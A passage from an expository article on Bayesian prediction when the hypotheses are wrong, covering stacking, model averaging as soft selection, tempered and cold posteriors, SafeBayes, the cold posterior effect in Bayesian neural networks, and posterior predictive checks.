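Leaving out each observation in turn requires fitting every model $n$ times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight its posterior draws to approximate leaving out each observation. They refit only for the observations where a diagnostic indicates that the approximation is unreliable. They found that the resulting estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter, and that stacking was unstable in very small samples.

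A mixture whose weights are positive and add up to 1 can't match a true mean outside the range of the predictions. If the true mean were 1.5, the best mixture of 0 and 1 would have an excess error of 0.25. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports that dropping the requirement that weights add up to 1 may improve predictions when the true model is missing. Here, a weight of 1.5 on the hypothesis that predicts 1 would match the true mean, but dropping the requirement risks more extreme weights when data are scarce.

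Stacking can also give a good mean but a poor distribution. The 40/60 mixture has exactly the right mean, but its variance is 1.24 when the true variance is 1. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats the general point that no weighted mixture can reproduce a truth formed in some other way. With eight hypotheses, many sets of weights give the same mean, and so the same squared error. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the weights by log score, which in their example gave almost the same squared error.

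### Averaging is a soft choice between hypotheses

*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) is a response to another researcher's comparison of ways to combine models, in which Bayesian averaging did worst. Minka calls the averaging "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data. The weights are spread out only because limited data can't yet identify which one, and they move to a single hypothesis as evidence arrives.

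Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each hypothesis classifies points by one circle, and an equal vote of the three is always right. Bayesian averaging starts near the equal vote, but as the training set grows, it moves its weight to the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls. Minka notes that this would happen even with error rates as close as 20% and 19.99%.

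His remedy is to stay Bayesian but treat every weighted combination of the original hypotheses as a hypothesis. If the original hypotheses predict 0 and 1, the new ones are all the weights $w$ from 0 to 1, each of which predicts $w$. These include the true value, 0.6, and the posterior average converges to it.

A larger model needs more data and more computation. In a simulation with three regressions, each on one input, Yao and colleagues compared stacking with a mixture model that learned the weights and the coefficients together. The mixture model took about 30 times as long and predicted worse in all their settings, which had sample sizes from 4 to 50.

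### Changing the temperature

The example with overstated noise suggests another remedy. The log-odds grew a hundred times too slowly, so multiplying them by 100 would repair the posterior. A **cold posterior** does this to every hypothesis at once:

$$p_T(\theta\mid D) \propto \big(p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}.$$

At temperature $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. As $T$ falls, the posterior mode outweighs everything else by a growing factor, and in the limit $T\to0$ only the mode is left. In the example, $T=0.01$ gives exactly the posterior that a forecaster with the right noise variance would have.

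With a true mean of 0.6, cooling worsens the prediction because the posterior reaches 1 sooner. Warming helps, but no fixed temperature is enough. To keep the typical prediction near 0.6, $T$ has to grow as about $n/4$, where $n$ is the number of observations.

A related method raises only the likelihood to a power $\eta$ and leaves the prior alone. An $\eta$ below 1 gives the data less weight. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior shrinks its variance but doesn't change its mean, so the mean prediction stays the same. Changing $\eta$ affects the mean prediction in the same way as changing the ridge penalty, with the penalty proportional to $1/\eta$. Tuning $\eta$ by squared error on held-out data is therefore equivalent to tuning weight decay.

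#### Replacing the likelihood

Jewson reviews a more general approach. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $q$ over hypotheses that minimizes the average negative log-likelihood plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the prior. This definition makes sense even if no hypothesis is true, and another loss can replace the negative log-likelihood. In the example with exponential outcomes, a posterior built from the squared error $(y-\theta)^2$ would settle on the mean, 1, instead of the median. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the scale of the loss, since multiplying it by 10 makes the posterior much narrower without changing where it settles.

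### A regression with the right answer on the list

Grünwald and van Ommen found that the posterior mean can do badly in linear regression even when one of the hypotheses predicts the mean perfectly. They averaged over regression models with 0 to 50 inputs. In the true process, the mean outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance at all inputs.

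In the misspecified version, each data point had a 50% chance of having all its inputs and its outcome equal to exactly 0. Otherwise, it was an ordinary point with noise of variance 1/20. The average noise variance was therefore 1/40, the same as in a comparison experiment where the model was right.

When the model was right, standard Bayesian averaging did very well. When the model was misspecified, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis for up to about 100 examples, and most of the posterior probability was on models with far too many inputs. It eventually recovered, but this took longer when the researchers allowed up to 100 inputs, and they suspect it would never recover with an unlimited number.

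The points at zero lie exactly on the right line and carry no information about the slopes, but they lower the estimated noise variance to about half of the real variance at the informative points. Random scatter then shifts the posterior toward including extra inputs. The noise is understated here, unlike in the example where it was overstated, so $\eta$ should be below 1.

The trouble is not specific to averaging. One version of the experiment kept all 50 inputs and used a Gaussian prior, so the posterior mean and mode of the coefficients coincided, and the single resulting prediction also did badly. Predicting from only the most probable number of inputs was consistently a little worse than averaging over the different numbers.

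Their repair, called SafeBayes, tries a range of values of $\eta$. For each one, it predicts every observation from those before it, averages the log loss of individual posterior draws over the posterior, and sums these averages. It then keeps the $\eta$ with the lowest total. It scores the draws separately because the averaged distribution had a good log loss throughout, as it had to by the part of Solomonoff's argument that still holds. The averaged distribution got that log loss by mixing hypotheses into a distribution unlike any one of them, and in that case log loss is a poor guide to squared error.

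SafeBayes was much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. In a related experiment with polynomials, it chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4. Leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error also found a good $\eta$. Cross-validation with log loss performed very badly, as did the usual Bayesian method of choosing $\eta$ to maximize the probability of the data.

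Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say that someone still has to check whether similar failures occur in real data. The problem was smaller but persisted when the easy points were near zero rather than exactly zero.

### When the temperature stops mattering

Choosing a temperature, and so the power on the likelihood, from the data can be unreliable. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared several ways of doing this in a simulated regression on three inputs, where the fitted model sometimes left out an important input. SafeBayes and leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error gave roughly constant powers as the sample grew. When the important input was missing, cross-validation with log score gave a power that shrank roughly like $1/n$, so that 5,000 observations had about as much total weight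 as 100. Some methods, including splitting the data once into training and test sets, gave an infinite power in a fixed share of samples, which discards the prior entirely.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that the choice of power often matters little when there is enough data. If the posterior concentrates around one best-fitting hypothesis as data accumulate, the predictive distribution approaches that hypothesis's own predictions for every power within a fixed range above zero. This holds even if the model is wrong.

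Tempering changes how fast the posterior settles, but where it settles depends on the list of hypotheses. This is reassuring for the example with overstated noise, where the ordinary posterior and the repaired one agree after 1,000 observations. In the example with a true mean of 0.6, no fixed temperature can help in the long run, since every one leads to the prediction 1.

In small samples the temperature can still matter a lot. McLatchie and colleagues found that it affected predictions of a yes/no outcome in some samples of 100. They warn against using their theorem to justify a single fitted hypothesis, which can fail badly after a short run of identical outcomes, as with the part that passed three tests. They also point out that Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's assumptions, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

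### Cold posteriors in neural networks

The dispute over temperature in neural networks began with *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020). They sampled the posteriors of popular networks with Markov chains and found that the averaged predictions were systematically worse than those of a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Cooling the posterior to a temperature far below 1 improved the predictions significantly, for example in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs. They questioned the value of approximating the posterior more accurately if the true posterior predicts poorly.

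A statistics blogger replied within days in *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), asking how good the posterior could be when it is "inaccurate or bogus". Researchers have since proposed four main explanations.

- **Data augmentation.** Programs usually train image networks on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, which a standard likelihood doesn't describe. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect in their own experiments to this practice, but later work found that it can persist when the likelihood treats the copies properly.
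- **The likelihood.** People filter and clean image collections before anyone trains on them, so the labels are more reliable than the model assumes. This is the same error as overstating the noise, and cooling corrects it in the same way.
- **The prior.** Independent Gaussian priors on the weights may favour implausible functions. Fortuin and coauthors reduced the effect by using priors with heavier tails.
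- **Approximate inference.** Odgers and colleagues showed that a cold posterior can help even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right. In linear regression, cooling compensates for the variance that the mean-field approximation overstates at inputs like the training data, and warming helps at unfamiliar ones.

The last explanation is irrelevant to squared error in linear regression, but it matters for log loss and for any model in which the average prediction depends on the spread.

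Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the effects of the prior and the inference method. They trained networks without data augmentation on three image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they combined four families of prior with several approximate inference methods and lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to one ten-millionth.

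The inference method made a large difference, while the family of prior made almost none, even between distributions with very different tails. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for mean-field variational methods and mixed for the linearised Laplace approximation. It was weak for particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart so that they don't all reach the same solution. Pushing apart the networks' outputs instead of their weights made the temperature matter slightly more.

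The most relevant measure here is the root Brier score, a form of squared error for probabilities. The mean-field methods scored worst on it, even at their best temperatures, and Laplace was second worst. The particle methods often matched or beat a single network trained with weight decay.

These results fit the idea that much of the effect comes from poor approximations, at least for methods that are practical to run. They don't show how the exact posterior would behave. Cheng and colleagues tested only simple priors, with fixed widths, and kept the training settings with the best validation accuracy, which may not be the best for squared error.

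In other tasks, the likelihood seems the part of the model most likely to be wrong. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the future reward from each action in a game. They ran a Bayesian version at five temperatures from 0 (the posterior mode) to 1. Performance rose as the temperature fell, even in the game they had used to tune the settings at $T=1$.

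The usual model assumes that the prediction errors in this task are Gaussian, but statistical tests frequently rejected that, and a logistic distribution did no better. In a game with no randomness, a player with a perfect strategy would make no random errors, so a model with a fixed noise variance overstates the noise. The trained weights also had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one improved performance. This result differs from that of Cheng and colleagues, but the tasks and inference methods also differ.

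### Checks

A forecaster rarely knows in advance whether the hypotheses are wrong in a way that matters. A **posterior predictive check** tests for such errors by simulating data sets from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) combines these checks with stacking, and argues that conclusions from a model that predicts the observed data badly are hard to trust.

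The overstated noise is easy to detect by comparing simulated outcomes with real ones. Ten outcomes simulated from the model have a variance of about 100, while ten real ones have a variance of about 1. The model would produce a variance that low about once in 60 million tries. In the regression of Grünwald and van Ommen, half of the real outcomes are exactly zero, but the model never simulates an outcome of exactly zero.

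A true mean of 0.6 is harder to detect with little data. After 10 observations, an average of 0.6 is ordinary under either hypothesis. After 100, when the posterior has typically settled on 1, the simulated averages scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so an observed average of 0.6 is four standard deviations too low. The forecaster has to compare the right feature, because in this example the variance would look normal.

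Jewson also describes sensitivity analysis, in which the forecaster refits the model with a slightly different likelihood and checks whether the conclusions change. For example, replacing Gaussian noise with a heavier-tailed distribution shows whether a few extreme outcomes strongly affect the predictions.

The most direct check is to compare the squared error of the posterior mean, the mode prediction and the stacked prediction on held-out cases. Choosing the stacking weights or any temperature using those cases would bias the comparison toward the methods with the most to tune. The cases should also resemble those the predictions will be used on, since a model that does well on familiar inputs can do badly on new ones.

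By the earlier rule, telling two predictions apart takes about $16s^2/g^2$ cases, where $g$ is the gap between them and $s$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. In the example with overstated noise, after 10 observations, it takes about 70 cases to see that the mode predicts better than the predictive mean. Once the posterior has settled on 1 when the true mean is 0.6, the predictive mean and the mode make the same prediction, so comparing them can't reveal the error with any number of cases. Adding the stacked prediction to the comparison makes the error detectable with about 100 cases.

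If the stacked prediction is clearly better, the list of hypotheses is probably missing something. Yao and colleagues would ideally replace the list with one larger model that contains the existing hypotheses as special cases, and they recommend stacking when building that model takes too much work.
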